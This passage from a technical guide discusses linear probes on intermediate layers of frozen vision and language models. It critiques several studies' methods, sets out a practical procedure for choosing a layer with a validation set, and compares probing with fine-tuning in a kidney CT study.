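Odonnat and colleagues used one penalty strength at all eight positions in their vision models, although the feedforward activation is up to four times as wide as the residual stream. The same penalty strength constrains a wider layer less, so this choice could have helped the feedforward activation where the penalty was too strong for the narrower features, or hurt it where a small dataset needed a stronger penalty.

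They did standardise the features, but their baseline is the direct output of the last block. Most of these models normalise that output before the output head, and their standard features are the normalised version. Leaving out this step may have weakened the baseline, especially compared with the normalised vectors that worked best in language models. Adding the normalised output to the comparison would be an easy way to check this.

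Training size doesn't always affect the gain from earlier layers in the way their width would suggest. On the datasets with groups, Uselis and Oh's earlier layers usually had more features than the last layer, yet they led it by more when the probes trained on little target data. In that setting, however, the rest of the target data was used to choose the layer.

The number of settings tried matters most when researchers choose among them on the test set. Uselis and Oh tried nine combinations of learning rate and penalty per layer for probes trained on the original data. In a ResNet with seven earlier layers, the best earlier result is therefore the best of 63 attempts, while the last-layer result is the best of nine. The extra attempts don't bias results measured on a separate test set, although they still take computation.

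### A practical procedure

1. Set aside a test set and don't use it until the end. Make the validation set as similar as possible to the data the probe will have to classify.
2. Run the backbone once over the labelled data and save pooled features from several depths, including the last. In a vision transformer, also save the feedforward activation. In a language model, save the output of the second normalisation. Keep both the summary token and the token average if the model has both.
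3. Standardise the features and fit a linear probe at each position, with the same range of penalties.
4. Compare the best candidate with the best last-layer probe on the validation set. If exactly one of the two is right on a share d of the n examples, the difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 1,000 examples and d = 10%, that is one point, so a lead of less than two points is weak evidence, especially after a search over many layers.
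5. Among candidates that score about equally well, take the earliest if speed matters. Otherwise keep the last layer.
6. Measure the chosen probe and the last-layer probe once on the test set, and report both.

The second step takes little extra compute, because one forward pass computes every layer. Odonnat and colleagues collected all eight positions in every block this way and wrote the pooled vectors directly to disk. For a ViT-B at standard 32-bit precision, averaged features from the residual stream after all 12 blocks take about 37 kilobytes per image, or 1.8 gigabytes for 50,000 images. Adding the feedforward activations brings the total to about 9 gigabytes, and saving all eight positions takes about 26 gigabytes.

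Using an early layer also reduces the computation needed for each prediction, since the engineer can delete every block after it. In 84 of the 383 groups, Batra and colleagues' index chose a layer in the first fifth of the network, and probes there beat probes on the last layer by 2.30 points on average. Batra and colleagues estimate that stopping at these layers reduces both computation and model size fivefold. The estimate for model size is too high for many language models, because the table of word vectors has to stay. BERT-base has about 109 million weights, and keeping two of its 12 blocks leaves about 38 million, a reduction of less than threefold.

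A probe saves more compute the earlier the layer it reads. A probe at 60% depth in a language model makes about 40% of the blocks unnecessary, while one on the last block's feedforward activation saves almost nothing.

### When fine-tuning is the better choice

Sometimes no layer of a frozen network is good enough. Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, studied 2,619 CT scans from 788 patients. Their backbone was pretrained to outline organs in 9,200 abdominal scans, a task close to the new one. They froze it and trained a linear probe at each of its five stages to predict whether each kidney was abnormal.

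The probe at the fourth stage did best, with an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.570 at the last stage. A randomly initialised network reached 0.544 at its best stage. Fine-tuning the pretrained network raised the AUROC to 0.840, a far larger gain than moving the probe from the last stage to the fourth.

The gap of 0.235 probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model also received masks that marked the kidneys, tumours and cysts. Without masks, fine-tuning on scans cropped to the kidneys averaged 0.712. Liang and colleagues don't mention masks when describing the probes. If the probes had no masks, the fairer gap is about 0.11, which is still three times the gain from using the better stage.

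Pooling may explain part of the remaining gap. The probes used features averaged over the whole volume, although they had to tell the left kidney from the right and the median lesion was only 1.2 centimetres across. Fine-tuning can change the features so that information about side and small lesions survives averaging, which a frozen backbone doesn't allow. Pooling each kidney separately would have been a quick test before fine-tuning.

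If probes at several depths still do poorly with suitable pooling, searching more layers is unlikely to help much. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a sensible next step if there are enough labels and memory. When the test data differ in distribution from the training data, the engineer should still compare the fine-tuned model with the best frozen probe on shifted validation data, because fine-tuning can damage features that would have worked on the shifted data.
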